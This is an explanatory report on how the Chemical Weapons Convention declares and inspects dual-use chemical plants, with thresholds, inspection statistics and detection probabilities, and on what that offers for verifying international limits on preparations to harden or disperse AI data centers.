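# How Arms Control Has Declared and Inspected Dual-Use Latent Capacity, and What That Offers for Limits on AI Compute Preparations

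## What is latent capacity, and what would limits on AI compute preparations have to verify?

In arms control, latent capacity is lawful equipment, sites, stocks or skills that shorten the time a state needs to acquire a forbidden or feared capability. A pesticide factory is an example, because some of its equipment and know-how could also be used to make nerve agent. Treaties that ban a weapon usually leave such capacity legal, because modern economies depend on it, and try to monitor it instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors to ordinary chemical plants. An Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) access to places outside its ordinary nuclear inspections. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members photograph one another's territory from aircraft.

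Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. Developing the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which mostly sit in large, visible data centers. Rival states might one day agree not to move that computing into sites that are hardened (able to survive attack), hidden or dispersed. AI compute preparations are steps that would make hardening or dispersal faster without amounting to either. One example is an empty underground hall with a power supply. Because it contains no chips, it would not break a rule against hardened computing, but it could shorten a later move to a hardened site by years.

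### Terms

Most latent capacity is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian uses and military or otherwise restricted ones. Phosgene, for example, is a gas that killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. How much a rival should worry about such capacity depends largely on breakout time, the time a state would need to move from its permitted posture to the restricted one once it decided to. A familiar example is the weeks or months that a country with a lawful uranium enrichment plant would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb.

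A declaration is a state's formal report of specified sites, activities, stocks or plans to a treaty body or to the other parties, such as a yearly list of chemical plants and their output. Correctness is whether what the state declared is true. If a state reports that a plant made 200 tonnes when it made 300, the declaration is incorrect. Completeness is whether the state declared everything it should have. If it leaves out a second plant that it should have declared, the declaration is incomplete even if every figure for the first is right. Completeness is usually harder to check, because nobody has told the inspectors where to look. States therefore rely on national technical means, which are their own tools for monitoring another state without entering its territory, such as satellites that photograph missile silos.

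Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking of AI rules along the same line. Inspectors would need to confirm that declared (self-reported) uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, including in a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper describes six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power draw, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The first three work only when chips are installed and running, so they could not detect an empty hall or a crate of unopened processors. Preparations would have to be checked through the other three, whose effectiveness Baker and colleagues call unclear, and through satellite images, which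 they count only as a less robust supplement.

### Why a state might want its rivals' data centers exposed

The best-known argument for keeping AI data centers vulnerable comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, might build weapons that undermine even nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behavior, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it finished, first by covert means or cyberattack and in the last resort with missiles. Each side, expecting this, would hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name deliberately echoes nuclear "mutual assured destruction", but MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than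 retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate and defend the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

Pre-emption requires a target within reach. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are within reach today, because frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Protecting these projects would take time and effort that a racing state would rather spend on research. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid any hardening that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. If a state hardened its projects anyway and refused to negotiate, they would treat it as having shown its intentions.

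Others who have examined the argument agree that it depends on AI projects being exposed to attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides a Chinese threat against an American project into three steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power, China attacks, and the United States backs down. He gives them probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, or roughly a one in four chance that all three happen and slow AI by six months or more. He lists hardened underground data centers and training spread over many sites among the reasons the United States might not back down. Partial protection could be worse than none. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects came to resist cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on ballistic attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

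A serious objection is that states cannot see each other's progress well enough for any of this to work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits, describes two possible errors. A state may miss a real advance, such as a new model design that needs no unusual hardware. Or it may mistake ordinary activity for a threat. For example, American analysts might notice China stockpiling high-end chips for a nationwide cloud service, wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead, and set sabotage in motion.

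Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that transparency measures would reduce it. The first point is fair, but under MAIM a misreading could lead to an attack. On the second, *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the reasoning is circular, because the threat of attack is supposed to win the right to inspect, yet a credible threat needs a red line that the threatening state can already monitor. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at things like advanced chip-making or the concentration of chips in data centers. Limits on preparations would also be early and physical, and they would fall on the kind of activity that the chip-stockpile example shows is easy to misread.

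Some analysts would oppose these limits. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make its AI ecosystem resilient enough to ride out an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, disputes the premise that building human-level AI first would automatically bring dominance. If these analysts are right, a ban on hardening could forbid something useful. The case for limiting preparations holds only for states that have already decided they are safer when both sides stay vulnerable.

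### Why a ban on hardening is weak if preparations are free

Suppose two such states agree never to run AI chips in hardened sites, but their agreement doesn't cover preparations. In this made-up example, digging and reinforcing a hall takes 30 months, bringing in power and cooling takes 24, and getting chips delivered takes 9. These jobs can be done at the same time. Installing and testing the chips then takes another 3 months.

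| What the state already has | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 months |
| Chips only | 33 months |
| Hall | 27 months |
| Hall, power and cooling | 12 months |
| Hall, power, cooling and chips | 3 months |

The state in the bottom row has kept to the ban throughout. Its rival, though, has gone from almost three years' notice to three months', and the rival needs time of its own to notice the move, make sure of it, decide and act. The ban protects the rival only as long as

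time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

If detection and response together take six months, the ban still does its job in the fourth row and fails in the fifth.

The table also shows that some preparations are more dangerous than others. A warehouse of chips saves no time if the hall has not been built, because the slowest unfinished job determines how long breakout takes. A well-verified limit on that one job might keep breakout time long without any limit on the others. A limit on chip stocks alone would be easier to get around, since a state could take chips from its existing data centers, though it would lose their output during the move. A state can also use many small existing buildings instead of one large new hall, which avoids the excavation.

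### Five preparations and their innocent explanations

Five preparations would do much to shorten the move, and each has an ordinary business reason behind it.

- Empty underground or reinforced halls. Developers put up shells before they have tenants, and old mines and bunkers offer secure space at a steady temperature. Protection against third parties is now a reason too. Drones hit Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026, and Iran warned that other American technology companies could be next, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).
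- Spare power and cooling connections. A grid connection can take years to get, so an operator that expects to grow asks for more than its first building needs. Duplicate lines also keep a site running during repairs.
- Stocks of uninstalled AI chips. Chips can arrive before the building is ready, operators keep spares, and buyers who fear export controls order early.
- Prefabricated data center modules, which are factory-built units with racks, power equipment and cooling already inside. They can be quicker to put up than a conventional building, and they suit remote places such as mines.
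- Standby contracts for dispersed sites. Banks and hospitals pay for backup space elsewhere so that a fire or flood does not stop their work.

An inspector could learn little about an owner's intentions from seeing any of these preparations. The reinforced hall is the most awkward case, because the attacks that give an honest operator reason to build one also strengthen a government's motive to harden its facilities. Any workable limit would have to be based on things an inspector can establish, such as quantity, location, or whether several preparations occur together.

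### Five tests for a verification mechanism

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare their largest AI training runs. He asks what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what else would be revealed in the process, and whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. His questions lead to five tests when adapted to compute preparations.

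Some preparations are easier to observe than others. Excavation and power lines leave visible marks on the ground, while a standby contract is a document in a filing system and a boxed chip looks like any other freight.

The parties need a threshold, because without one a state can creep forward in steps too small to justify a protest, a tactic both Delaney and MIRI call salami-slicing. A threshold is easier to draw for chips, which can be counted, than for spare power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to forbid any concentration larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. For spare power, the parties would have to agree on how much room for growth is normal, which differs from one operator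 to the next.

Can the mechanism find undeclared cases? This is completeness again, and a regime that only ever visits declared sites will fail it.

The inequality above gives the standard for whether detection would come in time. A yearly visit is frequent enough if breakout takes 33 months, but close to useless if it takes three months.

States might not accept such intrusive inspections. Daley's example is the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty and how much opportunity for spying a government could accept, rather than seismologists' estimates. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection. Inspecting data centers would also be sensitive, because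 an attacker could use a survey of a site's walls and power feeds to target it.

Daley's central claim is that in AI, improving one part of verification can make another part worse. For example, better analysis can catch more violations but also let inspectors infer more secrets. He also describes a more modest agreement in which states warn each other of large steps but don't cap them. For preparations, states would declare their data halls and chip stocks without limiting how many they could have.

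### Where things stand in December 2026

No known international agreement limits any of the five preparations. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that provides for a register of AI chips, monitored facilities and challenge inspections. Its cap on unmonitored chips would cover a warehouse of uninstalled chips but would not limit empty halls. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

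The most recent multilateral text is the Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on November 9, 2026. The list of signatories has changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and was still open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither list includes the United States or China.

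The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publication of non-sensitive findings, and faster sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers commit to disclosing known risks, supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and having a means of shutting down models under their control. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

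All of this concerns models and the conduct of the people who build them. The text has no provision on where data centers are located, how strongly they are built, or how many chips are in storage. The French government's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the same sentence in the Canadian version omits it. The commitment most relevant to hidden sites is a promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers to raise "systemic risks". An engineer who knew of an unreported underground data hall could conceivably use one, but the Call gives other governments no right to learn what the engineer said.

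## Which lawful chemical plants must be declared, and what sets off the duty?

Unlike the Paris Call, the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its member states to report some of their spare capacity, and has done so since 1997. Every year they send details of ordinary chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty. The negotiators had to decide which legal plants were worth reporting, and they mostly went by what a plant makes rather than what it could make. As a result, a factory that could make a weapons ingredient but doesn't can lawfully go unreported.

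### A ban that depends on purpose

The Convention treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, takes the place of a fixed list of banned poisons. A toxic chemical is one whose action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The rule also covers precursors, the ingredients that react to form toxic chemicals. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

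A pesticide company may hold 50 tonnes of a toxic ingredient if it has customers for all of it, but a defence laboratory may not hold the same amount for protective research that needs only a few grams. The type of chemical also matters. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, an official American commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the example that police may use some toxic chemicals but may not use nerve gas to catch escaping prisoners.

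The criterion is valuable because it covers chemicals nobody has invented yet, but it is much less useful to an inspector. Almost every chemical plant holds something toxic, and no inspectorate could check the purpose of all of it. The negotiators therefore added three lists, called schedules, to show where verification should concentrate. According to their preamble, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (OPCW, 2019).

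The difference mattered in practice in 2019, when the member states changed the lists for the first time. They added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013, last revised in 2022). Any member that had made those substances as weapons in the previous 22 years had already broken the treaty, but it had no duty before the change to report them as Schedule 1 chemicals. The American commentary predicts that most states will still look mainly to the schedules when deciding what counts as a weapon.

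### Three schedules and a catch-all

Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, blister agents and some of their closest precursors, which have very few peaceful uses. Doctors have used one of them, a nitrogen mustard, as a cancer drug called chlormethine. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. In Britain, 11 organisations had licences in 2025 to make, hold or use these chemicals for pharmaceutical, medical or research purposes, and only two were allowed to make them, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

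Schedule 2 chemicals have more civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of mustard gas but also an ingredient of some inks and dyes. Part A of the schedule lists three toxic chemicals, and Part B lists precursors. Sometimes a company must report a chemical it doesn't want. PFIB, a poisonous gas in Part A, is a by-product of making fluoropolymers (plastics used in non-stick coatings, among other things), and plants normally destroy it on site.

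*Annexure on Chemicals*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, lists the criteria for including a chemical in Schedule 3, one of which is that industry may produce it in large commercial quantities. Phosgene is on this schedule, and so is triethanolamine, which is used in cosmetics and detergents but is also a precursor of a nitrogen mustard.

The last class, "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), is a catch-all for plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals that are not on any of the lists. It covers most carbon compounds but not polymers, and it exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. A lower threshold applies to chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Those elements occur in nerve agents and mustard gas, so a plant that already handles them is probably closer to being able to make a weapon.

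In Britain, OCPFs account for most of the declarations. In 2025 one organisation reported under Schedule 1, nine under Schedule 2, none under Schedule 3, and 66 for unlisted organic chemicals, down from 153 in 1998. The count alone does not show how many of the plants that dropped out no longer exist and how many are idle or running below the threshold.

### The thresholds

For Schedule 1 chemicals, a state may run one small-scale facility and a few others that make very small amounts, and it must report each facility's plans for the coming year at least 90 days before that year begins. For all other chemicals, the duty starts when the amount a site handles in a year passes a set weight. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the treaty text in *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, the source of the Schedule 2 figures below, and in *Regime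 for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, the source of the figures for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

| Class | Activity that counts | Declare above | Open to routine inspection above | Years that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg | Previous three, or next |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | Same | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Same |
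| Schedule 2: precursors | Same | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Same |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Previous, or next |
| OCPF: all unlisted organic chemicals at a site | Production | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Previous |
| OCPF: one chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Previous |

Production means making a chemical by a reaction. Processing is physical work, such as purifying or blending, and consumption turns the chemical into another one. A company that buys a pesticide's active ingredient and mixes it for sale hasn't produced it, though some such companies have mistakenly declared themselves as OCPFs.

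For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. A plant that uses 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must therefore declare that use, but the OPCW has no right to check the declaration by routine inspection.

The thresholds leave some large gaps. States need not report mixtures that are 30 percent or less of a Schedule 2 precursor, so a plant can handle 100 tonnes of a 30 percent thiodiglycol solution, which contains 30 times the threshold amount, without having to declare it. A plant that makes 25 tonnes each of four different phosphorus compounds also need not be declared, because no single compound reaches 30 tonnes and the total of 100 tonnes is below 200. Flexible plants that make small batches of many products are the most likely to escape declaration in this way, and they may also be among the easiest to convert.

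Storage alone also does not oblige a state to declare a site, nor does importing or exporting a Schedule 2 chemical. A warehouse could hold hundreds of tonnes of a precursor without appearing on any list of sites. Its contents might still show up in the national totals, because each state also reports how much of each listed chemical it imported and exported, and with which countries. The OPCW compares the two countries' reports of each trade, which should reveal a shipment that the buyer hides but the seller reports. However, the figures often disagree for innocent reasons. States apply different rules to mixtures, goods leave in December and arrive in January, and clerks confuse units. The OPCW handbook calls these mismatches a major and long-standing problem.

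### What a Schedule 2 declaration contains

In a Schedule 2 declaration, the state tells the OPCW the site's name, operator and address. For each relevant plant on the site, it identifies the building, describes the main activities, and reports whether the plant produces, processes or consumes the listed chemical and whether the equipment is dedicated to that work or multipurpose.

The state then declares how much of the chemical the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous year, and why. If the site used the chemical, the state gives the type of product. If the site sold it domestically, the state must specify whether the buyer was another manufacturer, a trader or someone else. If the site exported it directly, the state names the countries. A state that has just joined the Convention supplies three years of these figures.

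The state must also report each plant's production capacity for every Schedule 2 chemical the plant makes. Capacity means the most the plant could make in a year with its current process, based on a test run or, if there is none, on design calculations. For a multipurpose plant, the state assumes that the plant makes nothing else all year. Suppose a plant makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a six-week run and spends the rest of the year on other products. At 2 tonnes a week, its capacity is about 104 tonnes, almost nine times its actual output. Production capacity comes closer to measuring latent capacity than anything else in the declaration.

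The capacity declaration covers only the Schedule 2 chemicals that a plant makes or plans to make, not others that the same equipment could produce. It also goes to the OPCW's staff, not automatically to other governments. A member state may ask for the list of declared sites, with their locations and the names of their chemicals, but the treaty does not entitle it to see capacities or quantities. A rival therefore has to rely on the OPCW to notice if a plant's capacity is out of proportion to its business.

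At least 60 days before each year begins, a state must also declare how much of each chemical it expects its sites to make, process or consume, and roughly when, preferably to within three months. If a company later adds to its plans, the state must report the addition at least five days before the work starts. The five-day rule applies when a plant starts working with a listed chemical for the first time, when a declared plant adds another one, and when a company raises a site's forecast for the year.

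According to the OPCW handbook, many reports of extra activity miss the five-day notice deadline, and in many cases the OPCW learns of the activity only from the next annual declaration or during an inspection. Annual declarations are due 90 days after the year ends, so if an unannounced run begins in early January, almost 15 months can pass before the state has to declare it.

### How much less an OCPF entry contains

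An OCPF entry includes the site's name, operator and address, its main activities, and the approximate number of plants that make the relevant chemicals. The state reports output only in broad bands of under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or more than 10,000 tonnes. For plants that make chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the bands are somewhat narrower and apply to each plant. The state doesn't have to name the chemicals, and the entry doesn't cover capacity, customers or next year's plans. The five-day rule doesn't apply either.

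With so little information, the OPCW has had trouble telling which entries belong on the list. Some companies reported polymers or inorganic chemicals, which don't have to be declared, and in most such cases nobody noticed until inspectors arrived. Some governments left closed plants out of their yearly update, assuming that this removed them from the list, but the OPCW took the omission to mean that nothing had changed. In 2008 it asked states to replace the whole list every year. They now do this for about 99 percent of OCPFs, and fewer inspections are wasted.

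### Why idle capacity can go undeclared

The OPCW warns in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* that chemical weapons could re-emerge if someone repurposed an existing chemical facility. But a state's duty to declare a plant depends on the plant's actual production in a past year or planned production in the next one. For Schedule 2 chemicals, processing and consumption count too. A state need not declare a plant that could make a listed chemical but hasn't recently and has no plans to, however easy the plant would be to repurpose.

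One practical reason to base the duty on production rather than capability is that inspectors can compare a company's production figures with its invoices and stocks, whereas assessing capability depends on an engineer's judgment. A duty to report every plant that could make a precursor would also probably bring in a large part of the organic chemical industry. However, basing the duty on production leaves the regime with the least information about plants that could make a precursor but are not doing so, which is the condition a patient violator would prefer.

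Some provisions close the gap for plants with a weapons past, but not for ordinary factories. Under the strictest, a state must declare any facility designed, built or used since 1946 to carry out the final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical, or to fill weapons, even if it never ran or no longer exists. The state must also destroy the facility, unless the treaty's members agree to its conversion. Facilities able to make less than one tonne a year are exempt. States must also declare any site that has made a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical for weapons since 1946, in any quantity.

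The three-year rule for Schedule 2 helps more with ordinary plants. When a site stops, the state must keep filing "nil" declarations, which report no activity above the threshold, and the site drops off the list only after three idle years. A Schedule 3 site can drop off after one. States may also file a form indicating whether the plant has closed, been dismantled, or is still running on other products. The form is voluntary, although this is the most useful information for estimating breakout time, since a dismantled plant takes far longer to bring back into use than one that is merely shut.

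### One plant over three years

A hypothetical plant shows how these rules work together. Its one set of reactors can make thiodiglycol (Schedule 2), triethanolamine (Schedule 3) or an unscheduled paint solvent.

In Year 1 the plant makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol, 40 tonnes of triethanolamine and 250 tonnes of solvent. Demand then collapses. The owner shuts the plant for all of Year 2, keeps the equipment in working order and plans no production for Year 3. But an unexpected order comes in, and on June 1 of Year 3 the plant starts a six-week run of 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol, its only production that year.

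| Class | What the state owes for Year 1 | For Year 2 (idle) | For Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Full declaration, and the site is open to inspection | Nil declaration | Notice by May 27, then a full declaration |
| Schedule 3 | Declaration, but output is too low for inspection | Nothing | Nothing |
| OCPF | List entry in the lowest band | Nothing | Nothing |

The rules work fairly well here. The OPCW knows where the plant is and that it can make about 104 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, and the nil declaration keeps the plant on the list while it is idle. The rules are weakest when the plant restarts. If the state forgets to send the notice due on May 27, its next scheduled report is not due until March 31 of Year 4, ten months after the run began and more than eight months after it ended.

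A second plant next door has identical reactors but has only ever made the paint solvent. For Year 1, the state declares it as an OCPF, giving its address, a product group and an output of "under 1,000 tonnes". For Year 2, the state does not have to declare it at all. Nobody ever has to report that the plant could make about 104 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. If the owner switched to thiodiglycol in Year 3, the state would have to give five days' notice. If it cheated by giving none, the OPCW would have no earlier capacity figure to make it suspicious.

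### How punctual states are

By the March 31, 2026, deadline, 66 states had declared their activities for 2025 and another six had reported that they had none, according to the OPCW's April 2026 note, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*. Three more had warned that they might have difficulty filing on time.

The record for 2024 is more informative, because late reports have had a year to arrive. Of the 90 states that declared activities, 69 were on time and 21 were late. Ten of the 21 filed within a month of the deadline, including Belgium, Iraq and Latvia, which were one day late. Kuwait filed on March 30, 2026, almost a year late, and its report included a Schedule 2 plant site. States are more punctual in declaring planned activities. Of the 37 that declared Schedule 2 or 3 activities planned for 2026, only Belgium and Türkiye missed the deadline, by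 a few days each.

A delay of a few days hardly matters in a yearly report, but after a delay of a year the OPCW is learning about activity that may have begun more than two years earlier. These figures also measure only the punctuality of states that filed. A state can file on time and still overlook a plant, and the OPCW has found Schedule 2 and 3 sites that had been running for several years before their governments identified and declared them.

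## What do chemical inspections check, and what have they found?

OPCW inspectors can visit a declared plant above the inspection threshold without suspecting it of a violation. By the end of August 2025, they had made 4,891 of these routine inspections in more than 80 countries, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The visits test fairly well whether a declaration is correct, but they reveal much less about whether it is complete.

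### At a Schedule 2 plant

The hypothetical plant that made 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol would qualify for a visit. Under the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, its government would get at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors arrived. They could stay for up to 96 hours, or longer if both sides agreed. The OPCW may make at most two such visits to a site a year, and it must choose dates that nobody can predict exactly. The inspectors must confirm that the site has no illicit Schedule 1 chemicals, that the declared quantities are right, and that nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol to weapons.

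The UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes how an inspection proceeds. A team of two to four inspectors hears a company briefing and may take a tour. The team then looks at the production plant, control rooms, waste treatment, laboratories and warehouses, and often at disused plants. Inspectors also tend to ask to see the first-aid room and the fire station, and the guide tells firms to have information ready about gas detectors, air filters and the medicines on site. The likely reason is that a plant making nerve agent would have to protect its workers far better than one making an ink ingredient, and the extra equipment would be hard to explain.

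Afterwards the inspectors go through production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stock records for the past three calendar years and the current one. From these they work out a mass balance:

opening stock + production + purchases = use + sales + waste and losses + closing stock

Suppose the plant began the year with 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol, made 12, sold 9, used 1 in its own products and lost half a tonne as waste. It should have 3.5 tonnes left. If the tank contains only 2.5, a tonne is missing, and the company has to show whether it leaked, left in an unrecorded shipment, or never existed because a meter was wrong.

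The weakness of this method is that the company supplies nearly all the numbers. It could make the books balance by forging its invoices and production log to match. The calculation also covers only the declared chemical, so it would not reveal a secret batch of something else made from other ingredients.

Chemical analysis could catch that batch. The treaty requires sampling at Schedule 2 plants to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but the British guide describes it as an occasional extra. Company staff draw the samples while the inspectors watch, and two more inspectors usually join the team to run the tests. The team tests the samples on site if it can and sends them to an outside laboratory only as a last resort.

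On their first visit to a Schedule 2 site, which should take place within a year of its first declaration, inspectors also assess the risk it poses. They consider how toxic its chemicals are, how much it stores and how much it can make. They also consider its "capability and convertibility", meaning how readily the site could start producing toxic chemicals, storing them and filling containers or munitions with them. This is the closest a routine inspection comes to measuring latent capacity.

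This judgment affects only how often inspectors return and how thorough they are. A plant that could switch to making a weapons ingredient within a week doesn't violate the treaty by having that latent capacity, and inspectors can't order the owner to remove equipment.

### At a plant making unlisted chemicals

An inspection of an OCPF is shorter, and inspectors start with less information. The state gets at least 120 hours' notice and the visit lasts up to 24 hours, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Because the declaration doesn't name the plant's products, the inspectors learn most of what they know about its processes from the company's briefing. They check in particular that the plant isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. They may see records only where both sides agree that this would help, and the state may limit their access to protect secrets. In Britain, they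 check the previous year's total output and the records up to the day of the visit.

Five days' notice is probably enough to empty and rinse a reactor. Traces might survive in drains, seals or waste tanks, but inspectors would find them only by taking samples.

The OPCW chooses these sites by a random draw weighted by geography, what it knows about each site, and proposals from member states. The draw also covers Schedule 3 sites. The OPCW counts a site with both kinds of plant as already inspected once it has visited either kind, which makes another visit less likely.

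The two kinds of inspection share a yearly cap for each state. The cap is three plus 5 percent of the number of Schedule 3 and OCPF sites the state declares, or 20, whichever is lower.

| Sites declared | Most inspections in a year | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The cap spares countries with large chemical industries a heavy burden, but it also means inspectors can visit the smallest share of sites in the countries with the most plants that could be converted.

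### The results for 2024

The most recent full figures are in OPCW (2025), the organisation's annual report on 2024. The last column here shows the days that inspectors spent on each class divided by the number of visits.

| Class | Sites declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share of those open | Inspector days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
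| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 11 |

Half of the declared Schedule 2 sites were below the threshold for inspection. Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) took up just over half of the inspectors' time, yet 97 percent of those open to inspection had no visit that year.

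The inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the most serious of their findings. According to the British guide, they can record one when missing records prevent a mass balance, or when a company keeps them out of places they need to see to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. An uncertainty therefore means that inspectors could not confirm compliance, which falls short of proof that anyone has broken the treaty. Uncertainties are very rare, and other governments take them as a sign that the inspected state may be violating the treaty.

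Eleven inspections produced an "issue requiring further attention". These are substantial mistakes, such as a plant that should have been declared, a listed chemical that the company left out, or a badly wrong quantity. The state then has to correct its declaration. In 108 of the 200 inspections, the team recommended that the state provide more information in future declarations. These recommendations usually concern small problems, such as an out-of-date owner, the wrong product code or a miscounted plant. Three more OCPF visits were wasted because errors in the declarations had made the sites look open to inspection when they were not.

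Inspectors use sampling less than any other method, although it depends least on a company's honesty. They took samples in only six of the 200 inspections, up from none in 2021 and 2022 but still below the 11 in 2015. From 2015 to 2024, they took samples in 55 of 1,923 inspections, or about 3 percent.

The trade figures were worse than the inspection results. States reported 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members in 2023, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The exporter's and importer's accounts disagreed on 567 of those, or 70 percent, and the mismatches involved 89 countries. Most of the mismatches are probably clerical errors. But a real diversion would look much the same, so comparing the accounts will do little to reveal diversions until states keep better records.

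OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 inspections in 2025, the same number as the year before, in 39 countries, but doesn't cover what the inspectors found. Inspections of Schedule 2 sites rose from 42 to 49 and inspections of OCPFs fell from 137 to 130, while the numbers for Schedules 1 and 3 stayed the same.

### The argument over 210 or 241 inspections

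From 2015 to 2019, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. The pandemic cut that to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and the number has not fully recovered. In November 2025, member states approved a budget for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

India wants the OPCW to keep to the higher figure of 241 inspections. Its delegation argues in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* that this would restore an established level and so should not count as an increase. If money runs short, it suggests paying for the extra inspections with late payments and other leftover funds from 2024. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) also supports a return to 241.

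The obstacles to more inspections are mostly practical. India asked for more inspections, funded partly by savings on administration, but also praised the OPCW for keeping its budget flat. The budget decision calls on 32 states to pay overdue contributions and leaves the 2027 figures open to revision. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing even the 210 inspections planned for that year. It had done about 45 by then, roughly on schedule.

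The two numbers are closer than one would expect from the argument. If the OPCW had sent 31 more teams to OCPFs in 2024, and none anywhere else, it would have visited 3.8 percent of them instead of 3.1 percent.

### What a 3 percent inspection rate can catch

Suppose N sites are open to inspection, k of them are violating the treaty, and inspectors pick n sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one violator is

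1 − C(N−k, n)/C(N, n).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every visit goes to an innocent site, so subtracting it from one gives the chance that at least one visit goes to a site that isn't innocent.

In 2024, inspectors visited 137 of 4,441 other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). If each facility was equally likely to be selected, a single violator had about a 3 percent chance of being visited. With five violators, the chance that inspectors would visit at least one was 14.5 percent, and there would have to be about 22 violators for that chance to reach one half.

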